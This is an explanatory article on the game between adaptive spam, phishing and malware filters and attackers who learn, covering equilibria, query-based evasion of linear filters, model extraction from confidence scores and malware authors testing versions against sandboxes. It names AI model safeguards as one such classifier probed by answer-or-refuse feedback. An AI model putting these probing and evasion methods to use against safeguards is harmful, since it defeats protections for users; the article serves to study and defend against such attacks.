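# How attackers and defenders adapt to each other when both learn online

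## The game between a filter and an attacker who learns

Spam filters, malware detectors and the safeguards on AI models are classifiers, programs that sort items (emails, files, requests) into classes, here harmless or harmful. Most learn to do this from labelled examples. Standard machine learning theory assumes that the items a classifier sorts in use come from the same source as those examples. This is close enough to true for many tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, because the animals don't change their appearance in response to the classifier. It isn't true of spam filtering, because spammers lose money on blocked messages, can find out roughly which ones arrive, and rewrite the ones that don't. The people who run the filter then collect and label the new messages, retrain the filter and redeploy it, and the spammers look for new ways past it.

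Researchers study this situation under the names adversarial classification and adversarial machine learning. In co-adaptation, the attacker and defender each keep changing in response to the other. The defender adapts through the update loop, a cycle of collecting data, labelling it, retraining and redeploying. Both sides learn online, which means they adjust as results come in.

The idea that a prediction can change the thing it predicts is wider than security. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gave it a general form, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. One of their examples is a navigation system that names the fastest road out of a concert, whereupon everyone takes that road and it is no longer the fastest. Write $\theta$ for the settings of the classifier. Ordinary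 training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest expected error on a fixed distribution of data. In the performative setting the distribution is $D(\theta)$, so it depends on which classifier is in use, and two goals come apart. A classifier is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use brings about:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S))$$

It is optimal if it has the lowest error when one judges every candidate on the data that the candidate itself would bring about:

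$$\theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Repeated retraining can reach a stable classifier, meaning one that retraining on the current data would not change, if the loss and people's reactions are smooth enough. A stable classifier can still be a bad one. Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a special case of this setting. In the basic version, however, the population reacts to each classifier as if it were the first ever deployed. A spammer remembers what worked last month, so modelling one requires a game with two learners.

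### Drift, evasion and poisoning

Concept drift is any change over time in the data a classifier faces, whatever its cause. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* shows that much of the drift in spam has nothing to do with filters. In one archive of spam from 2002, the word "christmas" surges late in the year, and "nigeria" and "lagos" surge in week 18 along with a wave of one particular swindle. Over the same period, spammers were also responding to filters that searched for whole words, by putting stray punctuation inside some tell-tale words and hiding invisible code in the middle of others.

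Ordinary drift would have happened with any filter, whereas an adversary's changes depend on the filter in use. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Classification*, because methods for concept drift let the source of the data change with time but not in response to the classifier. In symbols, ordinary drift gives a distribution $D_t$ and an adversary gives $D_t(\theta)$. Real data mix both. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, describe the drift in network attacks as permanent and only partly adversarial, since attackers change tactics because security teams track them, while legitimate users also pick up new habits. *ADAPT* (2025) likewise traces drift in malware detection to both benign and malicious changes. The distinction matters in practice because a defender can prepare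 for seasonal changes such as Christmas, but an attacker, as Michel and colleagues point out, chooses when to change.

An attacker has two broad ways to beat a classifier that learns. Evasion means changing an attack so that the current defence lets it through. Poisoning means planting or mislabelling data that the defender will later train on. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the older names "exploratory" for attacks that leave the training process alone and "causative" for those that alter it.

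When a filter is regularly retrained on new messages, evading it and influencing its training overlap, because a message that a spammer sends today to get past the filter may well be in next week's training set. Some messages may even be sent only to mislead the next round of training. Attacks can also differ in their aim. Huang and colleagues distinguish those that let harmful items through from those that cause so many errors that the filter becomes useless, for instance by making it block so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off.

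### The repeated game

The game is between an attacker and a defender, who runs and retrains the filter. In each round, the attacker chooses how to write a batch of messages, and some of them get through the defender's current filter. Each side then sees part of the result and may change what it does next. The attacker mostly learns whether the attack got through. Malware authors can often learn this in advance. *Trident* (2026) describes how they submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm. The defender sees the messages but does not know which were spam until someone labels them. The two sides can also move at different paces. The defender typically retrains at intervals, which *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) calls the most common response to shifting data, while the attacker can change a message at any time.

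For example, a spammer might have two tricks: breaking up suspicious words (A) and padding the message with innocent ones (B). The defender can concentrate the filter on either trick but cannot counter both well. The table gives invented figures for the share of spam delivered.

| | Filter concentrates on A | Filter concentrates on B |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer uses trick A | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Spammer uses trick B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

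Suppose for now that the spammer only wants to maximize this share and the defender only wants to minimize it. Then one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

A best response is the action that does best against what the opponent is doing now. With $u(x, y)$ for the share delivered when the spammer plays $x$ and the defender plays $y$, the spammer's best response is

$$BR(y) = \arg\max_x u(x, y)$$

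If the filter is on trick A, the spammer does best to use trick B, which delivers 0.5 instead of 0.1. But the defender then does best to move the filter to B, the spammer to return to A, and the defender to move the filter back to A. In every cell of the table, at least one player would do better by switching, so two sides that only ever answer the last move will repeat this cycle forever.

The way out is to choose at random. A mixed strategy is a choice made with fixed probabilities. Let the spammer use trick A with probability $p$ and the defender concentrate on A with probability $q$. The expected share delivered is

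$$u(p,q) = 0.1pq + 0.7p(1-q) + 0.5(1-p)q + 0.2(1-p)(1-q)$$

Trick A now delivers $0.1q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.6q$ and trick B delivers $0.5q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.3q$. The spammer will use whichever trick delivers more, so the defender keeps the worst case as low as possible by choosing $q$ to make them equal. This gives $0.5 = 0.9q$, or $q = 5/9$.

The spammer reasons the same way about the filter. A filter on A lets through $0.5 - 0.4p$ and a filter on B lets through $0.2 + 0.5p$, which are equal when $p = 1/3$. Substituting this value into either expression gives a delivered share of 11/30, or about 0.37.

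This pair is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone:

$$u(p, q^*) \le u(p^*, q^*) \le u(p^*, q) \quad \text{for all } p, q$$

The number 11/30 is the value of the game, the result that each side can guarantee by playing its equilibrium strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one:

$$v = \max_p \min_q u(p,q) = \min_q \max_p u(p,q)$$

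If the defender sticks to one setting, the best choice is A, and an attentive spammer will then get 0.5 of the spam through. The random mixture cuts that to 0.37, even if the spammer knows the odds, as long as the defender keeps the next draw secret. The spammer uses trick A only a third of the time, even though A has the best single result in the table, because the filter is on A more often than not.

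So far neither side moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium one side commits to a strategy and the other best-responds to that commitment. If the defender leads, the defender picks

$$q_L = \arg\min_q u(BR(q), q)$$

In this example that is 5/9 again, because committing first is no disadvantage in a zero-sum game with mixed strategies. Outside zero-sum games the order can matter, and modellers disagree about which order is realistic. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) has the defender lead because attackers can watch patiently before they act. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, has the attacker lead. The spammer transforms the spam, and the filter's owner builds a classifier after seeing the result.

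All of this presumes that the players know the table. Real spammers and real defenders do not, and have to learn by playing, so one needs a measure of how well a learner did that does not depend on knowing the equilibrium. The usual one is regret: how much worse the learner did than the best single fixed action in hindsight. For a defender who chose $y_t$ in round $t$ against the spammer's $x_t$, over $T$ rounds, it is

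$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y)$$

Suppose the spammer alternates between A and B and the defender always sets the filter against the previous round's trick. The filter is then wrong every time, and the share of spam delivered alternates between 0.7 and 0.5, an average of 0.6. A filter left on A throughout would have let through 0.1 and 0.5, an average of 0.3. The defender's regret is therefore 0.3 per round, and retraining on the previous round's spam let through twice as much as never retraining would have. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gives a simple example, a procedure whose average loss comes close to that of the best fixed strategy against any opponent.

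### The first spam game

Dalvi and colleagues were the first to work this out for an actual spam filter; *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with almost the same title, calls their approach pioneering. Their starting point was naive Bayes, at the time the standard method for filtering spam. A naive Bayes filter adds up evidence word by word. For each word $x_i$ it takes the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and it classes the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold:

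$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})} > \text{threshold}$$

The spammer has to bring that total below the threshold at the lowest cost. Each change to the message has a cost and lowers the total by some amount. Finding the lowest-cost set of changes that lowers it enough is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution in general. Dalvi and colleagues get as close to the optimum as they like by rounding the evidence scores and building up the answer step by step. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 and an added word cost 1, so the spammer would add at most about twenty words.

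Then comes the filter's reply. A defender who knows how the spammer optimises can work backwards from a message $x'$ to all the original spam messages $x$ that the spammer would have turned into it. With $A(x)$ for the spammer's disguised version of $x$, the probability of seeing $x'$ as spam becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Ordinary spam rarely scores just below the threshold because of a few words strongly associated with legitimate email, but disguised spam often does, and the new filter takes that into account.

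Dalvi and colleagues tested this on two collections of email. The better documented results are for Ling-Spam, a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. When blocking a legitimate message was penalized ten times as heavily as passing a spam message, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words. The filter that anticipated the additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the plain filter had blocked two. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164, so this attack was weaker but harder to counter.

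So against added words, the defender recovered everything the spammer had gained from the disguise. But the conditions favored the defender. The filter had the spammer's exact costs and budget, the spammer knew the filter's model in full but didn't know it would anticipate the disguise, and the training data were clean. Because the training data were clean, this is a study of evasion, although *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lists it among studies of poisoning. The 93 is best read as what anticipation can achieve when the defender predicts the opponent correctly.

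The forecast also covers only one move. In the two-by-two example, this is like the defender predicting that the spammer will use trick A, setting the filter to A, and cutting delivery to 0.1. A spammer who anticipated this would use B and get 0.5. Dalvi and colleagues say that they concentrate on one move by each player. They do so because the known methods for finding equilibria cannot search all the possible filters. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways to sort them, which makes over four billion possible filters for five features. They did prove that an equilibrium exists in the special case where each change to a message costs either one unit or an infinite amount, but computing it requires perfect knowledge of all the probabilities.

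They also ran a simplified version of the game for multiple rounds, in which the spammer kept treating every new filter as plain naive Bayes. When the spammer's attack was to add words, the game never settled, and the filter's results alternated between two levels. Dritsoula and colleagues object that each player in the 2004 model can adapt only once. Kantarcioglu and colleagues object that its spammer responds only to the old filter, never to the one that anticipates the attack. Both groups look directly for an equilibrium instead.

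### When one side's loss is not the other's gain

The zero-sum assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but it misdescribes spam in at least two ways. First, when the filter blocks a legitimate message, such as a letter from someone's bank, the defender loses but an ordinary spammer gains nothing. Fawcett notes that letting spam through causes slight irritation, while blocking a real message can destroy something important without a trace. Dalvi and colleagues accordingly weighted the second error 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as the first. The defender's fear of blocking real mail still helps the spammer, because it makes the defender more cautious about blocking anything.

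In a simulation by Kantarcioglu and colleagues, about 19% of undisguised attacks got through when the defender treated both kinds of error as equally bad. That rose to about 61% when the defender treated a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Disguise helped the attacker far less once it carried a penalty. At the lower of the two penalties tested, and with both errors treated as equally bad, disguise raised the attacker's gain only from 0.193 to 0.204.

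Spammers want profit and have no interest in harm as such, so they compare the price of delivering one more message with the return, whereas an opponent out to do damage might pay any price. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost 20 billion dollars a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about 200 million worldwide.

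Suppose, in the example, that trick A takes extra work worth 0.1 of a delivered message for every message sent. The spammer's return from A falls to 0 when the filter is on A and 0.6 when it is not, so the defender now needs the filter on A only 4/9 of the time to keep the spammer indifferent. The spammer still uses A one third of the time, because that fraction depends on the defender's losses, which have not changed. The share of spam delivered therefore stays at 11/30 and people reading their mail notice no difference, though the spammer's profit drops to 1/3. The spammer abandons A only when the extra work exceeds 0.5 of a delivered message per message sent, and delivery then falls at once to 0.2.

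Dritsoula and colleagues argue that earlier work was too pessimistic because it gave the attacker goals exactly opposed to the defender's. In their own model, the attacker collects a reward and incurs a penalty if caught, and the defender also loses from false alarms. Yet they find that this game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, because the false-alarm loss depends only on the defender's choice of filter. Adding the same amount to the attacker's payoff doesn't change what the attacker should do, and the two payoffs then sum to zero. The extra work for trick A doesn't break the equivalence either, since it depends only on the spammer. The equilibrium still requires the defender to randomise, now among filters that set a threshold on how much the attacker stands to gain.

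The equivalence can fail when a cost depends on both players' choices together. In Kantarcioglu and colleagues' model, a heavily disguised advertisement sells less, but the spammer loses those sales only on the copies that the filter lets through.

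## What each side sees and how it updates

Neither side knows the payoffs in advance. A spammer learns how well a trick works by sending mail, and a defender learns what the filter misses when someone complains. How fast either side can correct itself depends on what feedback it gets, how hard it is to obtain, and how long it takes to arrive.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes an exchange between Facebook and phishers, who steal passwords by luring people to fake login pages. The phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, and Facebook filtered on the text. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, code and images. Facebook turned to users' spam reports, signs that text had been disguised, and the network addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through other people's infected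 computers. The paper divides a round like this into four phases: the attack runs unnoticed, the defender notices and prepares a response, the response works, and the attacker notices and looks for a way around it. The defender wants the first two phases to be short and the last two to be long.

### What an attacker learns from a probe

An attacker sees at least a yes-or-no result: a spam message is delivered or blocked, a file is labeled clean or malicious, or an AI model answers or refuses a request. This is called bandit feedback, because the attacker sees only the result of the action it took and not of the alternatives. It therefore learns more slowly than it would if it saw the results of every possible action.

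Many systems reveal more to attackers. *B@bel* (Stringhini, Egele and colleagues, 2012) explains that a spammer can learn from a mail server's replies whether the server has blacklisted the sending computer, whether the sender should try again later, and whether the recipient exists. The spammer can then stop using the blacklisted computer for a while, retry after a few minutes, or permanently remove the address from the list. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 35% of the addresses used by Cutwail, a large spam network, did not exist, so a spammer who reads the replies can save about a third of the effort.

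A confidence score tells an attacker more still. If a change to a message lowers its spam score from 0.93 to 0.88, the attacker knows that the change helped, whereas the bare label "spam" would have been the same both times. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise scores of this kind. In logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the confidence $p$ depends on a weighted sum of the $n$ features:

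$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x - T$$

Each exact score therefore gives one linear equation in the $n$ weights and the threshold $T$, and $n+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole model.

An attacker who sends a probe mainly risks losing the email or account used to send it if the defender catches it. Losing an email hardly matters. On Facebook, a hijacked account with real friends is worth much more than a fake one, and Stein and colleagues observe that attackers use hijacked accounts more carefully.

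### How many probes it takes to evade a filter

Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer full knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much of that knowledge a spammer could get by experiment. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, may submit any other message, and sees only the verdict. The attacker also has an ideal message $x^a$, the one with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

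$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Success doesn't require a map of the filter. The attacker only needs a message that passes and costs at most $k$ times as much as the cheapest message that passes. With $c(x) = 0$ for "passes", that is

$$c(x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a(x) \le k \cdot \min_{x':\,c(x')=0} a(x')$$

Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable in this sense if the number of queries an attacker needs to guarantee success grows at most polynomially with the number of features $n$ and with the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two starting messages. Trying all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ words would take too many queries.

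Their results concern linear filters, which, like naive Bayes, compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the attacker starts with the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the passing one, until the filter's decision changes. This takes at most $n$ queries and locates a point near the filter's boundary. The attacker then searches along each feature to find its relative weight. Each step of the search halves the remaining uncertainty, so the total number of queries is roughly $n$ times a logarithm of the precision wanted. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the attacker can get as close to that lowest cost as desired.

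Words are harder because a word is either present or absent, with nothing in between. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. But the attacker can find a good message without deciding this. Starting from the message that passes, the attacker drops every unnecessary change and then looks for single changes that can replace two others. If all changes count equally, the message left when no such step remains has at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is because if some passing message had fewer than half as many changes, at least one of them would have a larger effect than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so another replacement would have been possible.

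To test this, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled, and simulated a spammer who mails a test account and checks which messages arrive. They ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times.

| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Median changes needed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
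| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |

So 23 times as many words took ten to twelve times as many queries. A rough count explains most of this. The version of the method in the experiment pairs up the current changes and tries replacing each pair with each available word, so $m$ changes and $n$ words take about $mn/2$ queries. For 23 changes and 23,000 words, that is about 264,000, close to the median. The number of queries grows more slowly than the word list because a longer list contains stronger words, so the spammer needs fewer changes.

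In more than half of the runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one, and it never needed more than 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first useful word, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. The filters did not change during the runs. At one test message a second, 261,000 queries take three days, and a filter that its owner retrains every night would have changed in that time. Lowd and Meek say that a spammer who knows the domain needs far fewer queries, and they leave open whether knowledge of the current filter helps against later versions.

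*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result from linear filters to any filter whose blocked items or passed items form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The number of queries is still polynomial.

### Opened mail and scanned files

Spammers could learn what got through without test accounts by using web beacons, which are images in an email that sit on the sender's own web server. When someone opens the message, the mail program fetches the image and the server logs the request. If the link differs for each recipient, the spammer learns that the address works, that the filter let the message through and that a person opened it. ITPro Today's *Spam Beacons* found some kind of beacon in 82% of the spam that arrived in one person's mailbox in half a month. The article also says that spammers counted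 the image requests to bill their clients.

Mail providers began closing this channel in 2003. Internet News' *Hotmail Targets Web Beacons* (2003) reports that Hotmail users could now block images from senders outside their contact lists. Outlook 2003 blocked linked images by default, according to the University of Vermont's *Blocking And Unblocking Images*. The programs could not distinguish beacons from ordinary pictures. Microsoft's *How to Disable Blocking of Web Beacons* explains that its webmail blocked any content that could serve as a beacon, whether or not it did. Readers of honest newsletters therefore had to click to see the pictures, and honest senders lost their count of readers. Marketers accepted this loss as a "necessary evil", in the words of ClickZ's *Microsoft Outlook 2003 Puts Open Rates in Question*.

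Gmail later restored the convenience of automatic images but let some of the signal through to senders. Rae-Grant (2013), in *Images Now Showing*, announced that Google would fetch images through its own servers and show them without asking. The sender then learns nothing about the reader's computer or location but, according to Google's *Turn images on or off in Gmail*, may sometimes still know whether someone has opened a message.

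Malware authors had a better channel in public sandboxes, services to which anyone could submit a suspicious program to be run in isolation and get a report of what it did. Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, looked for malware authors among the users of one of these, Anubis. They began with 32,294,094 submissions from 2006 to 2013 and removed bulk submissions by laboratories and companies, which left 6.7 million. They then removed files that had also arrived in bulk, files that the antivirus company Symantec or the scanning service VirusTotal had seen first, files that would not run, and "packed" files, whose code is compressed or encrypted and which they could not have checked by hand. That left 121,856.

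Someone who tests a program in a sandbox while developing it should submit a series of slightly different versions, so the researchers grouped near-identical files submitted within a week of each other. This gave 5,972 groups, averaging 4.5 files each. They labelled 157 groups by hand, trained a classifier on these, and ran it on the rest. It flagged 3,038 groups as probably coming from development. Antivirus programs recognized malware in 1,474 of these, and many of the others contained small programs written only to collect information about the sandbox.

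In one case, a program's author submitted three versions within fifteen minutes, each less than a minute after compiling it. The second version added a check that stopped the program if it was running in the sandbox, and the third only adjusted the check's sensitivity. The author was submitting a version, seeing the verdict and changing the program faster than any defender retrains.

In cross-validation, the classifier found 97.4% of the development groups and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. The total is probably still an undercount, because it leaves out packed files and everything that malware authors tested elsewhere. Graziano and colleagues expected some malware authors to move to private checkers once the study was out. Private checkers also appeal to them because they leave no copy of the file with defenders.

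What one attacker learns also reaches others. Graziano and colleagues mention websites that regularly post the internal details of sandboxes, and builder programs, free or for sale, that generate malware to order. Fawcett reports that "Nigerian money" spam declined quickly after police arrested the people behind the swindle, but variants kept circulating as other people took up the idea. Even if a defender makes probing harder for each attacker, attackers may still divide the work among themselves.

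### Withholding the answer

Attackers learn from the feedback they get, so a defender can slow them down by giving them less feedback or false feedback. Facebook hid a suspected phishing account's phishing messages from everyone except the person using the account. A phisher who checked the account would conclude that the attack was working. Stein and colleagues use this method to make their response work for longer.

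Stringhini and colleagues propose that a mail server which recognizes a spam program should reply that the recipient doesn't exist. The spammer then either believes the reply and deletes a working address, or stops believing such replies and has to keep mailing dead addresses too. In their experiments, misleading a spammer this way spared recipients later spam from the same source.

This also harms honest users, who rely on the same signals. Someone who mistypes an address needs the failure notice to correct it. Over 40 days on four university mail servers, the detector that Stringhini and colleagues built flagged 260,074 deliveries as spam, and they could not confirm 2,074 of those. Had the servers answered all the flagged senders falsely, up to 0.8% of the false replies might have gone to honest people, who would have believed that a correspondent's address no longer existed. Silent blocking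 also makes it harder for the defender to find the filter's mistakes. Users can complain about an open refusal and so expose a mistake, but they don't know to complain when they see their message on the screen and are waiting for an answer.

### What the defender learns, and when

User reports are the defender's most direct source of labels. Facebook collected explicit ones, such as marking a post as spam, and implicit ones, such as rejecting a friend request. Attackers file false reports too, so Facebook limited how many reports one person could make and gave more weight to reports from people with a good record.

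But nobody reports a legitimate message that never arrived, so the defender also has bandit feedback. It sees what happened to items the filter passed but not what would have happened to those it blocked. Facebook dealt with this by leaving a small group of users unprotected, who received more spam as a result. The classifier still made decisions for this group but the system did not act on them, so engineers could check, for example, whether people really rejected the friend requests that the classifier had marked as unwanted.

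A trap is an address or server that no real correspondent has a reason to contact, so whatever arrives there is almost certainly spam and can be labeled without anyone reading it. Fawcett notes that filtering companies used trap addresses to get a continuous, clean feed of spam. *HADES Attack* (2025) examined 29 email blocklist providers and found that they rely heavily on hidden trap servers, which an attacker could use to get innocent senders blocked.

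Few computer users can tell whether a file is malicious, so malware defenders need analysts, whose time is expensive, or other vendors' verdicts, which are least reliable on new files. Graziano and colleagues waited months, and in some cases years, before looking up VirusTotal's verdicts, to give antivirus companies time to catch up. They also searched the sandbox's records for files from twelve well-known targeted attack campaigns. For every campaign, the sandbox had received at least one file between one and 44 months before the public disclosure, but nobody had recognized it as malicious.

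Of the files in the flagged development groups, 228 later turned up on Symantec customers' computers, on average 135 days after the first submission. Part of that delay may be because an author can finish a program and wait before releasing it. In social networks the delays are shorter but the damage grows faster. In a phishing attack that Stein and colleagues plot hour by hour, stolen accounts sent messages that led to more stolen accounts, and the system detected the attack in the eighth hour.

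### Rules, retraining and learning from every example

How much use a defender can make of its labels depends on its limit on false positives (harmless items wrongly blocked). *Trident* shows how tight that limit is for malware. In one test, Gemini 3, a large language model, judged 1,000 files, half of them malicious, from reports of their behaviour. It caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. If one file in a thousand were malicious, 100,000 files would produce about 96 correct alarms and 8,800 false ones. So *Trident* has the model write detection rules instead, and discards any rule that matches even one of 7,006 known harmless files or fails certain technical checks. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 survived.

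Stein and colleagues value a fast response over a more accurate one. They prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rate applies to the users affected, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. Facebook could also respond to a suspicion with an extra identity check, which does less harm when the suspicion is wrong than deleting someone's mail or quarantining a program that a business needs.

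Adding a rule is the fastest deliberate update, and the defender can test it on harmless items first. Facebook's engineers once had to write, review and test new code for each new signal and send it to thousands of machines. They then built a small language for writing rules that they could load into the running system. But a rule is narrow, and an attacker who works out what it matches can often get past it by changing only that feature.

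Periodic retraining adjusts the whole classifier at once but has to wait for a batch of labels. *Trident* compares the options on Windows files from 2019 and 2020. A classifier trained only on the first month's files caught 93.6% of malware on average, and one retrained every month caught 95.8%, with slightly fewer false positives. The full *Trident* system, which combines a fixed classifier, the behaviour rules and the language model's own judgement by majority vote, caught 96.4% without any retraining. This suggests good rules can replace frequent updates, because malware authors find it harder to change what malware does than what its file looks like. But the language model is years newer than the malware, so its training data may have included information about it.

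The third option is online training, in which the classifier learns from each example as it comes in. During an attack, Facebook's programs could feed new data to such models every second or more often. This almost removes the delay between labeling an example and updating the classifier, but it leaves no time to check the labels, so a false report changes the classifier as quickly as a true one.

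The delays in the table come from particular systems and show the range.

| Who | What they see | How late | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Mail server's reply | During delivery | Stringhini and colleagues |
| Spammer | Request for a remote image | When the recipient opens the message | Internet News |
| Malware author | Sandbox report on a new version | Minutes | Graziano and colleagues |
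| Social network | How often people have posted a link | 10–15 milliseconds | Stein and colleagues |
| Social network | How many different people have posted it | Up to a day | Stein and colleagues |
| Social network | That a phishing attack is under way | Eighth hour, in one attack | Stein and colleagues |
| Mail filter's owner | Spam sent to a trap | On arrival | Fawcett |
| Antivirus company | A tested file on customers' computers | 135 days after the sandbox submission, on average | Graziano and colleagues |

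## Why two learners chase each other in cycles

In the two-trick spam game, the spammer can break up words (trick A) or pad messages with innocent words (trick B), and the filter can target either trick. When the filter targets A while the spammer is using it, 10% of spam is delivered. The spammer switches to B, which raises the share to 50%. The filter then targets B, which lowers it to 20%, and the spammer returns to A, which raises it to 70%. This cycle repeats for as long as each side responds only to the other's last move.

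The loop also occurs when both sides move at the same time instead of taking turns. If each responds to the other's last move, they pass through the same four combinations in the same order.

Over a full loop, the share of spam delivered averages 0.375, barely worse for the defender than the game's value of 0.367. But a filter set to A throughout would have let through only 0.3 of the same spam, so the defender's regret is 0.075 per round. Using trick A throughout would have delivered 0.4, so the spammer's regret is 0.025 per round. Neither figure shrinks as the game goes on, so neither side is a no-regret learner.

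Attackers and defenders cycle even when neither overreacts. If the defender remembers more than the last round and moves the filter only part of the way each time, and the attacker adapts just as cautiously, their strategies still don't settle at the equilibrium.

### Learning in smaller steps

The best-known cautious method is multiplicative weights, the procedure of Freund and Schapire that the first section gave as an example of a no-regret learner. The learner plays each option $i$ with some probability $x_i$. After each round it multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with what the option would have earned, and rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one:

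$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_i(t)\, e^{\eta u_i(t)}}{\sum_k x_k(t)\, e^{\eta u_k(t)}}$$

Here $u_i(t)$ is the payoff of option $i$ in round $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one round's results change the mixture. The defender's payoff is minus the share delivered. Suppose both sides start at fifty-fifty. The share delivered is then 0.4 for trick A and 0.35 for trick B. With $\eta = 1$, the spammer raises the probability of A from 50% to 51%. With $\eta = 10$ the probability rises to 62%, and with $\eta = 100$ to 99%, which is almost a best response.

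Multiplicative weights belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. The "leader" is the option with the best total so far. A learner who always played it would jump about, so the method subtracts a penalty $h$, the regularizer, which favours spreading the probability around:

$$x(t+1) = \arg\max_x \left\{ \eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} u(x, y_s) - h(x) \right\}$$

where $y_s$ is what the opponent played in round $s$. The penalty $h(x) = \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$ gives multiplicative weights, and $h(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$ gives a version of gradient descent. If the learning rate is very large, the penalty hardly counts and the learner best-responds to the opponent's whole history. This is an older method called fictitious play, which, as Anagnostides, Patris and Sandholm (2026), in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, point out, loses the no-regret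 guarantee.

Both formulas need the payoff of every option, including those the learner did not use. A defender can approximate these payoffs by running stored messages through the alternative filter. A spammer with bandit feedback has to estimate them by sending some messages with each trick, which adds noise.

### Circling the equilibrium

The cycle is easiest to see when the steps are so small that time is effectively continuous, with one unit of time equal to $1/\eta$ rounds. Multiplicative weights then becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In this equation, each option's probability grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the average.

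Let $p$ again be the probability that the spammer uses trick A and $q$ the probability that the filter is on A. Trick A then delivers $0.5 - 0.9q$ more than trick B. For the defender, a filter on A lets through $0.9p - 0.3$ less than a filter on B. The two learners therefore move according to

$$p' = p(1-p)(0.5 - 0.9q), \qquad q' = q(1-q)(0.9p - 0.3)$$

Both speeds are zero at the equilibrium, $p = 1/3$ and $q = 5/9$. Anywhere else the players are in one of four phases. When the spammer uses A more than a third of the time, the filter shifts towards A. Once the filter is on A more than 5/9 of the time, the spammer shifts towards B. When the spammer's use of A drops below a third, the filter also shifts towards B, and once the filter is on A less than 5/9 of the time, the spammer shifts back towards A. This is the same loop as with best responses, except that the players shift gradually instead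 of switching all at once.

Whether the loop shrinks, grows or stays the same size depends on how the distance from equilibrium changes. The right measure of distance here is relative entropy, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Add up the relative entropy from equilibrium to current play for both players:

$$H = p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{p} + (1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-p} + q^*\ln\frac{q^*}{q} + (1-q^*)\ln\frac{1-q^*}{1-q}$$

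The spammer's part of $H$ changes at the rate $(p - p^*)(0.5 - 0.9q)$, which equals $-0.9(p-p^*)(q-q^*)$. The filter's part changes at the rate $+0.9(p-p^*)(q-q^*)$. These rates cancel, so $H$ stays constant, and one player gets closer to equilibrium only as the other gets farther away. Play never leaves the closed curve where it started.

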